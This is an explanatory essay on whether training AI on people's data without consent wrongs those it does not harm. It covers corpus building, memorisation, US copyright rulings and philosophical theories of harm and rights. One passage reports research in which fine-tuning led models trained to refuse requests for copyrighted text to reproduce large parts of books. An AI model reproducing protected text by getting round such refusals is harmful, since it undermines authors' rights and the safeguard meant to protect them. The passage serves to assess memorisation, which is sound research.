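# Can training AI on people's data without consent wrong people it does not harm?

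## What training does with people's data, and what "harm" and "wrong" mean

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, music or code. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters, on examples until it predicts such examples well, rather than by writing out its rules. The collection of examples is called the corpus. Most of the examples come from people who wrote the web pages, took the photographs or typed the messages, or who appear in what somebody else wrote. Developers have mostly not asked these people for their consent.

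When AI is trained on people's data without their consent, some of them may be worse off, for instance because they lose income or privacy. Others are no worse off, and it is less clear whether they have any complaint. That depends partly on what training does with a document and partly on what we mean by harm, wrong and consent.

### From a web page to a weight update

Many text corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by automatic programs called crawlers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers filtered that archive to train a family of open language models. They started with 252.6 billion documents. Software discarded spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. It then removed exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recurred across pages, which left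 9.7 billion. One classifier sorted these into 24 topics and another scored their quality. The developers dropped many of the low-scoring pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times.

Olmo 3's training mix included 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those in the archive, though many of the rejects were duplicates of pages that stayed. Books and academic papers often arrive as PDFs, which software must convert to plain text. The mix contains about 84 million academic documents of this kind. In total it came to 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a larger corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic.

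The next stage is easiest to follow in Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, which published the whole training run so that outsiders could replay any step. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a program that shuffles the documents, joins them end to end with a separator between them, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. The cuts take no account of where a document begins or ends, so a window may hold the close of a recipe and the opening of a stranger's blog post. At every position in the window the model assigns a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, as a guess at which one comes next. The loss measures how bad the guesses were:

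L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model had been certain and right every time. The software uses the loss to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each weight would change the loss. An update rule then shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Open-1B's training run repeated this process for 80,957 steps.

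During the main phase, each step combined the gradients from 1,152 windows, about 4.7 million tokens. The average document in the corpus has 1,356 tokens, so it supplied about one part in 3,500 of a single step and one part in 295 million of the full run of 400 billion tokens. No document was repeated. A document's influence lasts beyond its own step, because every later update starts from weights it helped to change, but for an ordinary document that influence is very small.

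### What the finished model keeps

The finished model is a file of weights, stored without the training documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, they memorise particular examples up to roughly that capacity and then turn to general, reusable patterns. Experiments with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter. If the higher figure applied to Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, the model could hold some 5.9 billion bits. That is 20 bits, or two and a half letters, for each average document's worth of training text. The lower figure gives between four and five bits.

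Such an average is a poor guide to any particular document, because models do not spread their capacity evenly. A model can keep one passage nearly word for word and nothing recognisable of a million others. According to *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), all large generative models memorise some of their training data. Repeated text is more likely to be memorised, which is one reason *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives for deduplication. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns what the weights contain, from regurgitation, which concerns what the model outputs. A model may have memorised a letter that no prompt has yet made it output.

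Unlike the weights, the corpus contains the documents themselves. Ettinger and colleagues released their corpus to the public for transparency, as did Donaghy and colleagues. If someone's home address is in a public corpus, it helps them little that the weights did not retain it.

### Data subjects, authors and users

A person can be related to a piece of data in three ways. A data subject is someone the data is about. An author is someone who made a work that developers use as data, whether text, image, music or code. A user is someone who types into a service that stores what they type.

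Building Olmo 3 involved all of these people. For the PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues removed documents with government ID numbers or login details, and documents that linked medical, employment or similar information to an individual, unless the document was of a type meant for the public. The filter therefore removed bank statements but kept conference papers, even though both may give a person's name and employer. It took out 4.9% of the documents that reached it, and it serves the interests of data subjects. The crawler that gathered the PDFs also obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should leave alone, and it did not bypass paywalls. This respects the wishes of site owners, but it respects authors' wishes only where they match the owners'. Users were involved less visibly, through WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot.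 It supplied some of the good examples for the classifier that scored web pages for quality, so users' messages helped decide which pages the model trained on.

One person can have all of these relations at once. Suppose a woman writes a blog post about her own illness and her brother's, and asks a chatbot to tidy the prose before she publishes it. She is an author, a data subject and a user. Her brother is only a data subject. He has not agreed to anything, and her agreement does not count as his.

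### Harm

On the most prominent definition, which philosophers call the counterfactual account, to harm people is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it formally: an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. On this account, a developer that trains on a writer's essay has not harmed her if her life goes as well as it would have had the developer not used the essay. The answer depends heavily on which alternative is closest, because she may be no worse off than if the developer had left her essay out, but worse off than if the developer had asked her and paid.

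*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) raises two objections to the counterfactual account. First, suppose that Al breaks Tim's nose, but somebody else would have broken it if Al had not. On that account, Al does not harm Tim, even though Tim has a broken nose. Training on people's data is closely parallel, because a rival might well have used the essay if one developer had not. Second, suppose that Batman intends to give Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would have been, so the account counts this as harm, but it seems odd to call a missed present a harm.

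Under the main rival comparative definition, people are harmed when they are worse off than before. This doesn't easily cover someone born with a painful condition, who was never better off. A non-comparative definition covers that case, because it treats anyone who is badly off as suffering harm. But it doesn't easily cover a brilliant professor who loses a few points of IQ and is still brilliant. Unruh's hybrid account combines the two, so that a person suffers harm if they are badly off or if their well-being is lower than it was. Unruh also distinguishes suffering a harm from being harmed by a particular agent.

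The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg understood harm as a setback to an interest. This definition can cover more than the others, since even a trespass that the landowner never notices can set back an interest in Feinberg's sense, as Edwards points out in *Harm Principles*. Edwards also describes a definition on which a person is harmed if they are made worse off than they are morally entitled to be. If violating a person's right in itself makes them worse off, then every such violation is harmful on this definition. Unless otherwise specified, "harm" here means harm in the counterfactual sense.

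### Wronging, claims and consent

To wrong someone is to fail in a duty owed to that person, and other things being equal it calls for apology and compensation. A person can act wrongly without wronging anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry uses the example of a rich person who gives nothing to charity, which may be wrong even though no particular person can complain of having been denied their due. Breaking a promise, however, wrongs the person who received it. Similarly, a developer who wastes electricity on a pointless training run may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular, but one who tells a user that her chats will stay out of training and then trains on them wrongs her.

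According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to the first to do it. The duty can also be to refrain from something, such as entering the first person's house. People can usually waive their claims, as a homeowner does by inviting a neighbour in and a boxer does by entering the ring. According to *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, a punch that would otherwise violate the boxer's right does not do so in a legal match.

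Consent is a waiver of this kind. It permits a particular use that would otherwise go against the claim. Refusal is an expressed "no", so a person who never heard the question has neither consented nor refused. An opt-out system, which allows use unless the person objects, treats silence as permission.

To infringe a claim is to act against it when its holder has not waived it. Infringement may still be justified. If John is starving and eats the pie cooling on your window sill, he may be justified, but he should apologise afterwards and compensate you if he can. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that John permissibly "infringed" your right rather than "violated" it. Specificationists disagree, holding that your right over the pie never covered cases like John's. Thomson replies that they cannot then explain why he owes you an apology.

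### The puzzle

With these terms in hand, the case for thinking that training without consent often wrongs nobody takes three lines:

(1) An act wrongs a person only if it harms that person.

(2) The use of one person's data in training often makes no difference to how that person fares.

(3) So the use of one person's data without consent often does not wrong that person.

The arithmetic of training supports premise (2), since one part in 295 million is very little. Premise (1) resembles a step in what Edwards calls the grievance argument. The step is that one person has a grievance against another only if the other's conduct harms them or risks harming them. Edwards sketches the argument, which is about when the state may coerce people, but does not defend it. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* reaches a similar view through a theory of rights on which every violation of a right damages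 some interest of its holder.

The argument is valid only if "harm" means the same thing throughout. The step from (2) to (3) assumes that people are not harmed by what makes no difference to them. This is true on the counterfactual account. It is false if people have an interest in controlling their data and losing control is itself a setback, because they can lose control while their lives go on exactly as before. A broad definition of harm therefore makes (1) easier to accept but makes it harder to infer (3) from (2), and a narrow definition does the reverse.

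The conclusion also leaves open whether the developer acts wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. It applies to people individually, although there would be no model without all of them together.

Someone who has to judge a particular use can take the questions in this order:

1. Has the person really not been harmed? This tests premise (2).
2. Can an act wrong someone it does not harm? This tests premise (1) in its general form.
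3. Who has which claim? Data subjects, people whose data researchers study, and authors may each have claims against the use itself, whatever its effects, and any such claim would be a counterexample to premise (1). A claim to a share of the earnings bears on premise (2) as well, because a person who goes unpaid may be worse off than if the developer had paid.
4. Did the person consent, refuse, or never hear the question? This tests neither premise. If the person validly consented, there is no complaint of this kind to answer, even if premise (1) is false.
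5. Is the use justified anyway? The question arises only where the argument has failed and someone's claim stands in the way.
6. What does the developer still owe? John's pie suggests that even a justified infringement can leave a debt.

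## First question: has the person really not been harmed?

Premise (2) of the puzzle is that using one person's data in training often makes no difference to how that person fares. To check this for a particular use, we have to find out what the model can output, what has happened to the person's income and who can access the corpus. We then have to compare how the person fares with how they would have fared if the developer had left out their data and done everything else the same. A translator may be much worse off because AI models exist, but she may have been just as badly off if one developer had left out her translations.

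Training a model on someone's data can harm her in several ways. The model may reproduce her work or disclose a private fact about her. She may lose sales to the model itself or to large amounts of machine-made work like hers. Learning that her data was used may distress her. She may also be put at risk of these harms, even if none of them happens.

### What comes out of the model

If a model can output a book, people can read the book without paying for it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is by running more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. One exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. It had memorised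 the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and, given the book's first few words, could output nearly all the rest.

Most authors are not in J.K. Rowling's position. An earlier version of the study tested five models on 50-token excerpts. Slashdot's *Meta's Llama 3.1 Can Recall 42% of the First Harry Potter Book* reports that, on that measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. In a novel of 100,000 words, 0.13% is 130 words. One possible reason for the gap is that fans quote Harry Potter all over the web, so the training data may contain the same sentences many times.

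Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, and experts for both sides tried to get Llama to reproduce them. According to Judge Vince Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), Meta's expert could not get more than 50 tokens of the books from any model, even with prompts designed to make it regurgitate. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, and conceded that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

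For these thirteen authors, the check came out in Meta's favour. But Meta (2025) had made the broader claim in its reply brief that none of the original expression from any individual work remained in the model. A month later, Cooper and colleagues showed that this was false for at least one book.

Developers also train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, which makes the check harder to run. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested models from three companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) that refuse when a user simply asks for long excerpts. After fine-tuning, which is further training on extra data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the extra data. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the text is not in the weights.

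These experiments were all on books. Private facts need a stricter test, because 50 words can reveal a person's name, address and diagnosis, even though they wouldn't replace buying a novel. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits to store, and at 3.6 bits per parameter a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B could hold some 252 billion bits. Someone checking on behalf of a data subject should search the corpus for her name, if the developer allows it, and then prompt the model for each fact that turns up. If the corpus is public, someone may be able to find those facts there and harm her without using the model.

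### What one novel adds

A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, using the common rule of thumb of 1.3 tokens per English word. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1, that is one part in 115 million. If the 70-billion-parameter version spread its capacity evenly over the corpus, the novel's share would be about 2,200 bits, or some 270 letters. The real distribution is very uneven, as Harry Potter shows.

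Citing an expert declaration, Meta's lawyers similarly argued that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible" contribution to a model's performance. They added that the plaintiffs had not directly rebutted this, and that books worth so little as training data could not support a market in licences.

Yet according to the court's opinion, one Meta employee called books the best resources the team could think of, and the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Books are long, consistent and mostly well written, which helps a model work with long stretches of text. Even 200,000 novels of the length above would make up only 0.17% of the corpus, but together they could be worth a great deal, although any one of them is worth almost nothing.

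A book that contributes little to a model overall can still affect what the model knows about that book. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, reviews an experiment on 12,916 books in which models had to supply a missing name in a short passage. The experimenters compared books inside and outside Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta, among others, used for training. They estimated that inclusion improved scores by about 21–23% for GPT models and 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and Llama 70B, with no detectable effect for the much smaller Llama 8B. The effect was stronger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries elsewhere on the web. Sag questions these gains, and supplying a missing name is far from replacing a novel, but the experiment suggests that the effect of including a book is not always negligible.

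### Lost sales and the lost fee

An author can look for lost sales by comparing her sales before and after a model's release with those of similar books the developer did not use. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the thirteen authors' books, at least shortly afterwards. The authors offered no figures of their own. Such evidence can rule out a sudden collapse in sales but not a slow decline.

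The authors may also have lost a sale to the developer. Meta downloaded the books from shadow libraries, online collections that offer works for free whether or not they are under copyright, and the authors argued that Meta would otherwise have had to buy copies. Meta answered that it could have bought used copies or scanned library books, which would have earned the authors nothing. If Meta would have bought new copies, each author lost the royalty on one copy of each book. That loss is real but small, and authors already have a right to charge for copies.

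The authors' main argument concerned a larger sum, the fee they could have charged for a licence to train. This argument is circular. Suppose a homeowner says that people who enjoy the sight of her garden as they walk past have harmed her, because she has lost the fee she would have charged them. She has lost a fee only if she was entitled to charge one, so she can't use the loss to prove the entitlement. Chhabria made the legal version of this point. In every fair use case, the owner loses whatever she could have charged for the disputed use, so if that loss counted as harm, the question of harm would always be decided in the owner's favour. He therefore treated it as irrelevant whether a market for training licences existed or was likely to develop.

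It might seem that the counterfactual account avoids the circle, since it asks what would have happened and not what anyone was entitled to. Meta had been negotiating with publishers, and it gave up after confirming that LibGen, a shadow library, contained most of the works that certain publishers could have licensed to it. If Meta would have paid had it not used LibGen, then some authors are worse off than they would have been, and we can say this without assuming that they had any right to the money. (It is doubtful that the thirteen authors were among them. Publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for training, only one of them proposed a price, and Meta never approached the authors.)

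But Robin is also worse off when Batman keeps the golf clubs instead of giving them to him. To call a missed payment a harm, rather than a benefit the person didn't receive, we have to know that the payment was due, which is the point in question. The lost fee may help us work out how much a developer owes, but only after we have established on other grounds that it owes anything.

### A flood of similar work

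A model can reduce authors' sales without reproducing any of their text. If people use it to produce romance novels by the thousand, human romance novelists may sell fewer books. Lawyers call this market dilution. It matters to fair use, a defence in US law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair, and the most important is the effect on the market for the original.

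Two judges of the same court reached opposite views on dilution within two days. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which might also lead to an explosion of competing works. He held that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from this kind of competition. According to Publishers Weekly, he found the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from the books' purpose, but sent the claims about Anthropic's pirated copies to trial. The parties later settled.

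In *Kadrey*, Chhabria called the comparison inapt because a child who learns to write does not become a product that anyone can use to generate countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He expected that authors would often win such cases by showing market dilution. Meta won this one because the thirteen authors who sued had hardly mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it, and the ruling applied only to them.

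The US Copyright Office had taken a position similar to Chhabria's a month earlier. Its report, quoted at length in Geddes's *The New Art Forgers*, warned that the speed and scale of AI output threatened to dilute markets. It included imitation of an artist's style in that threat, even where no output closely resembled a particular work. Geddes thinks this is a mistake, because infringement has depended since the mid-nineteenth century on similarity between the protected expression in two works. If competition were enough, any new work in an established genre would be suspect, including those people write by hand.

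This objection is to counting the harm under copyright law, and Geddes does not deny that artists are losing out. *The New Art Forgers* cites a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in which a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators reported losing work to AI. Copyright law also disregards the sales a book loses to a savage review, but the author is still worse off. So a ruling that a developer caused no relevant market harm does not establish premise (2), and *Kadrey* was decided on what the authors had failed to prove.

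The first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled for the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The case involved 2,243 headnotes, and Ross meant its system to compete with Westlaw (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Because the two companies were direct rivals, harm is much easier to see here than in the case of a novelist and a chatbot. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). As of 5 November, US courts had still not settled whether AI training can be fair use (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

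The most helpful part of *Kadrey* for judging a particular use is its list of what the plaintiffs did not show: whether the model can produce works of the relevant kind, whether those works compete with the author's, how many sales they take, and whether a model trained without copyrighted books would have taken fewer. The last question matters because the right comparison is with a world that has such a model, not one without language models. A model trained only on books out of copyright might flood the market too, though Chhabria presumed that it would write worse. He also expected the answers to vary with the kind of work. Gardening guides are more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them, and an unknown crime writer is more exposed than Agatha Christie.

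### Each makes no difference, but all together do

Suppose a developer trains a model on 200,000 novels by different authors without permission, and the model costs each author $100 a year, or $20 million in total. If one novel were removed from the training data, the model would be practically as good, and that novel's author would still lose $100 a year. So if she complains that the use of her novel harmed her, the developer can truthfully reply that it made no difference to her, and can say the same to every other author.

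The reply is true but incomplete. If each novel contributes equally to the model's ability, using hers costs her a twentieth of a cent a year, but it costs novelists as a group $100 a year, nearly all of which falls on other people. So a use that does not harm the author of the data can still do harm. The developer also put together one corpus rather than making 200,000 separate choices, and each author is $100 a year worse off than if the developer had left out all the novels it had no permission to use.

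In fair use cases, courts ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's were unrestricted and widespread. This is why Chhabria could accept that one similar book has only a small effect on the original's sales and still think that millions of them matter.

However, a novelist whose books the developer never used also loses $100, because the model competes with her just as much. She may have a complaint against the developer about what has happened to her trade, but she can't complain that it used her work without asking. The other novelists share her complaint, and they would still have it even if they had all consented to the use of their books. So displacement does not explain what, if anything, is wrong with using a person's data without their consent.

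The exception is someone whose work by itself changes what a model can do. Geddes recounts that in 2023 the artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his distinctive style on sale under his name. If a model could not have imitated him without his pictures, using them left him worse off, and premise (2) is false in his case.

### Distress and risk

Some people are upset to learn that a developer has trained on their letters or pictures. Distress makes a person's life worse, so a use that leads to it is not harmless. But distress is an awkward basis for a complaint. People are usually upset because they believe the developer wronged them, and being upset can't make that belief true. And if distress were the only thing wrong with the use, the developer could solve the problem by keeping the training data secret.

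Suppose that training exposes each of a million people to a 1 in 100,000 chance that the model will disclose something damaging about them. We should expect this to happen to about ten of them. On the counterfactual account, the risk has not harmed the others unless they worry about it or pay for precautions. But nobody can tell beforehand who the ten will be, so a developer deciding whether to train has only the risk to go on. The grievance argument also covers conduct that only risks harm. An estimate of the risk should include what other people may later do with the model, such as fine-tune it. A developer can change a service it hosts, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

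### The uses that pass

Many uses pass all of these checks. Suppose a man explained on a web forum in 2012 how to fix a leaking tap. The model can't reproduce his post, which contained nothing private. He doesn't write for a living, and no developer would have paid him. He will never find out about the use, and the risk to him was always negligible. A private message can also pass, even if its writer told the company not to train on it, as long as the model has retained nothing of it and nobody outside the company can search the corpus. So can a novel that has been out of print for decades.

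These people are exactly as well off as they would have been if the developer had left their data out. Premise (2) is true in their cases, so whether the developer has wronged them depends on premise (1).

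## Second question: can an act wrong someone it does not harm?

Premise (1) of the puzzle is that an act wrongs a person only if it harms that person. One clear counterexample would refute it, and the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein offers one in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). While you are out, a stranger uses burglary keys to enter your home without damaging the locks, and naps in your bed. He wears a hairnet and lint-free, hypoallergenic pyjamas, and he weighs too little to wear out the mattress. He leaves everything clean, and nobody ever finds out.

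The napper has not harmed you on the counterfactual account, because your life goes exactly as it would have if he had stayed away. Yet he seems to have wronged you. Ripstein uses the case to attack John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Edwards defends a version of that principle but accepts that the napper wrongs the owner. They disagree about what the law may punish, but agree that premise (1) fails here.

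The undiscovered voyeur is a harder test. Gerald Foos, who owned a motel in the Denver area, reportedly spied on his guests' intimate lives for several decades, and the journalist Gay Talese wrote a book about him. As Boonin (2017) recounts, Foos insisted that he did no harm because the guests didn't know. Boonin sees a problem with the idea that what you don't know can't hurt you. Talese's book made it possible for former guests to find out, so philosophers prefer a case in which nobody ever learns of the watching.

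The napper uses your property, but a voyeur may only look, perhaps from his own window. Much of AI training is closer to looking, because the developer copies a text and leaves the original where it was. Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, describes two kinds of privacy harm, the unwelcome sense of being observed and the use of personal information against you, as in identity theft. An undiscovered voyeur who keeps quiet causes neither. But Calo also holds that privacy violations can occur without privacy harms, and harms without violations.

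Even if the napper and the voyeur both wrong people, it doesn't follow that developers do. Two of the harmless uses described earlier were training on a forum post about fixing a leaking tap and training on a private message after its writer had told the company not to. To tell whether either writer was wronged, we need to know why the nap wrongs someone.

### Authority over what is yours

Ripstein's explanation is that you are in charge of your bed and the napper is not. In *Property and Sovereignty* (2017), he starts from what he calls the naïve norm of property, that you must not interfere with things that aren't yours. If an umbrella belongs to you, you decide whether I can use it when it rains. You don't need a good reason for saying no, and I can't override your refusal by showing that I would make better use of it. On this view, affecting people and wronging them are different kinds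 of thing, so how much an act affects you has no bearing on whether it wrongs you. The napper therefore wrongs you without affecting you at all, while a neighbour who outbids you for a house may affect you greatly without wronging you.

Philosophers often justify this kind of authority by saying that property gives owners room to run their own lives, or that things are put to better use when they have owners. Ripstein thinks that neither justification fits the norm. An owner doesn't have to lend her property to other people even when they need it to run their own lives, and she may leave a useful thing idle. He proposes instead that no person is in charge of another, and that the norm of property extends this idea to people's things. This may look circular, because it justifies the owner's right to exclude others by saying that others aren't in charge of what is hers. Ripstein replies that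 circularity ruins an attempt to explain one thing by another, but is less obviously a fault in a theory that only tries to display a structure clearly.

Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, is not satisfied with this. Someone who gets a giant squid tattooed over her whole face in her early twenties uses her authority over her body unwisely, but other people must still respect her decision. Gardner thinks we still have to justify a system that gives her that authority, and he suggests looking at the system as a whole. Liberal property rights let owners be wasteful and petty, but they may lead to less waste and pettiness overall than the alternatives. If they don't, we should change the system, other things being equal.

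The difference between them matters for data. Beds have owners under any system of property we are likely to adopt, but it is an open question whether the man with the tap has any authority over what others do with his published advice. On Gardner's approach, we would compare a system that gives him this authority with one that doesn't. If all writers could veto every use of their published sentences, they could also block search engines, quotation and unfriendly reviews.

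A distinction in Ripstein's *Private Wrongs*, a book on tort law, makes the man's complaint look weaker still. It holds that others wrong you if they take charge of your means, which are your body and property, but not if they merely change the circumstances in which you use them. Voyiakis (2018), in *Means, rights, and opportunities*, illustrates this with a camera. A thief who steals it takes charge of your means, while a stranger who walks into the frame spoils your picture, perhaps causing you a great loss, but leaves you free to use the camera as you like. A developer who copies a forum post is like the stranger, because the writer can still edit the post, delete it or publish it elsewhere. The comparison fails if the words remain among the writer's means wherever they go, as Kant thought an author's speech did when he argued against the unauthorised printing of books.

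So we must know that the words are the writer's to control before we can say that the developer wronged him by using them. The licence fee raised the same difficulty. Ripstein's account is easier to apply when the developer gets the data through something that plainly belongs to someone else. A developer whose crawler broke into people's password-protected accounts to collect their messages would be much like the napper.

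*Property and Projection*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, deals with a case between these two. Protesters, artists and advertisers now project images onto other people's buildings, such as the words "Believe Women" on a Best Buy in New York, or a restaurant's health code violations on the restaurant itself. At least two owners have sued, and both lost because light is intangible and the projections did no economic harm. *Property and Projection* argues that the law should side with the owners, since a projection takes over their property for somebody else's ends and turns them into unwitting billboards. A developer who trains on an essay also uses it for ends the writer didn't choose, without taking it away from her. But nobody can see the tap post in a chatbot's answer the way people in the street can see whose wall a message is on. The comparison is closer where a model imitates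 a recognisable artist.

Authority also seems to protect people from too much. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* raises this difficulty for the thesis that people own themselves. If people had the same strong protection against every infringement, even trivial pollution would be impermissible, because it may settle on someone's skin and carry a small risk of mild irritation. An ordinary document has almost no effect on a model, but a defender of authority can't say that this is too little to matter, because on this view the size of the effect is irrelevant to whether there is a wrong. The defender can plausibly say that a slight wrong is easy to justify, but then a complaint based on authority alone may not weigh very much.

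### An interest in having the power to say no

David Owens tries to explain why the nap wrongs someone by appealing to people's interests. In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), he argues that besides ordinary interests, such as not getting hurt, we have normative interests, which are interests in what counts as a wrong, what deserves blame and so on. Taylor (2013), who reviewed the book, describes four of these. The one that bears on the nap is the permissive interest, an interest in being able to determine by your own say-so whether an act wrongs you. In this case, it is an interest in its being true that strangers wrong you if they sleep in your bed without your consent, which is different from an interest in keeping them out.

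The nap does not set back this interest. You wanted it to be true that such naps wrong you unless you agree to them, and it was true the whole time. Owens calls such an act a bare wronging, meaning that it wrongs you, but not because it goes against any interest of yours, even a normative one.

Owens gives a parallel account of promises, and Taylor illustrates it with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A spendthrift friend borrows money and promises to repay it, but the lender never believes him. On Scanlon's theory, a promise binds because the other person expects the promiser to keep it, so this promise seems not to bind. But if the friend did repay, his promise would make sense of his doing so, even if the lender didn't care about the money. For Owens, the promise binds because the lender has an interest in having authority over whether the friend repays. On this view, a company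 wrongs a user if it promises not to train on her messages and then does, even if she never believed the promise.

Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, objects that Owens hasn't explained why the nap is a wrong. Suppose Sally says that a man who sings a nursery rhyme wrongs someone on another continent, because that person has an interest in his not singing it. This wouldn't explain the wrong, since we can't see how the singing could make anyone's life go worse. Similarly, Healey can't see why your life should go better merely because society counts an act as a wrong, apart from any effect this has on how people behave. We already believed that the nap was a wrong, and positing an interest in its being one doesn't explain why it is.

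Healey also objects to the role of convention in Owens's theory, which holds that normative interests give rise to wrongs only where a suitable social convention exists. On this view, the napper would not wrong you if there were no property conventions. That may be acceptable for beds, but it is hard to believe about rape or experiments on people who haven't consented. Owens can reply that these acts are also wrong because they set back ordinary interests, whatever the conventions. Healey answers that a surgeon who operates without consent would then commit two wrongs, one against the patient's permissive interest and one against their ordinary interests. A patient who freely consented, but did not choose the operation in Owens's sense, could still complain of the second wrong, yet Healey thinks this patient has no complaint.

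Taylor is more sympathetic, but thinks we may be able to explain bare wrongings without normative interests. People can follow a social practice only if it is fairly regular and they can tell whether others are following it. A practice therefore can't have a separate rule for every unusual situation, so following it will sometimes do nobody any good. In an example from Owens, a father has lost interest in his grown-up children and stops keeping in touch. Taylor adds that the children don't care either. The father still seems to be failing in his duties, because the practice of parenthood doesn't make exceptions for families like his. The rule against sleeping in strangers' beds could likewise have no exception for harmless cases.

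For both Owens and Taylor, then, a harmless use of data wrongs someone only if there is a convention or practice against it. There has long been one against reading other people's private letters, and it is natural to extend it to messages that a user has asked a company to leave alone. In 2012, when the man explained how to fix his tap, there was hardly any practice about AI training that a developer could break. Crawlers were supposed to obey robots.txt, but that practice is for the benefit of site owners.

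### Expectations that people are entitled to have

Healey thinks the trouble comes from what Owens calls the injury hypothesis, the idea that an act wrongs people because it goes against some interest of theirs. If we don't assume this, interests can explain why there are wrongs, even though some wrongs set back no interest.

To show how, Healey turns to Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Rahul Kumar interprets these principles as establishing what people can legitimately expect of one another, so we wrong people when we fail to meet those expectations. (You are entitled to expect your neighbours not to burgle you even if you predict that they will.) Because of your interests in privacy and autonomy, you can reasonably reject a principle that lets others use your bed whenever they like. You can therefore legitimately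 expect people to stay out of it. The napper violates this expectation, and so wrongs you, whether or not he sets back any of your interests on this occasion.

For much the same reasons, you could reasonably reject a narrower principle that the napper might suggest, on which people may use each other's beds only if they are sure to leave no trace. Everyone would know that this principle was in force, so you could never rule out that someone had been in your bedroom that afternoon, and you would have to rely on strangers to judge whether they would leave a trace.

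This account distinguishes the private message from the advice about the tap without settling who owns a text. Users could reasonably reject a principle that let companies train on their private messages after they had said no, because they would lose a place to write freely. It is much less clear what interest the man could cite against a principle that lets developers learn from public advice about plumbing. Developers have interests too, since one that had to find and ask the author of every forum post could not use most posts. The account's weak point is the word "reasonably", which gives little help with an out-of-print novel, where both the writer and the developer have a case.

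Healey tries to show only that someone who thinks wrongs depend on ordinary interests does not need the injury hypothesis. He does not try to refute it in general.

### Loss of control as a harm

A defender of premise (1) can reply that the nap does harm you. Perhaps people have an interest in controlling what happens to them and their property for its own sake. If so, the napper sets back one of your interests even though the rest of your life goes on as before. Healey considers this reply in a footnote and has some sympathy with it, for instance in the case of sexual relationships. But he suspects we are more confident that harmless wrongs are wrongs than that we could identify such an interest in every case.

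This uses the broad sense of "harm" again, which defends premise (1) but gives up premise (2). If the user had an interest in controlling her private message, and the company took that control from her, it harmed her even though the model kept nothing of the message.

The view doesn't help everyone whose data developers use. The motel guests had an obvious interest in controlling who saw them undressed. The man with the tap gave up control over who read his advice when he posted it. If he says he kept an interest in controlling what machines learn from it, we can ask, as Healey asks Sally, how his life is worse when they learn it.

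### The case against harmless wrongs

Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, argues that perfect voyeurism, defined as covert watching or listening that nobody discovers or publicises, is not wrong. Doyle examines attempts by Stanley Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor to show that it is wrong, and concludes that they all fail. But Doyle thinks that voyeurism can do grave harm once it comes to light, and that to that extent the law should punish it severely.

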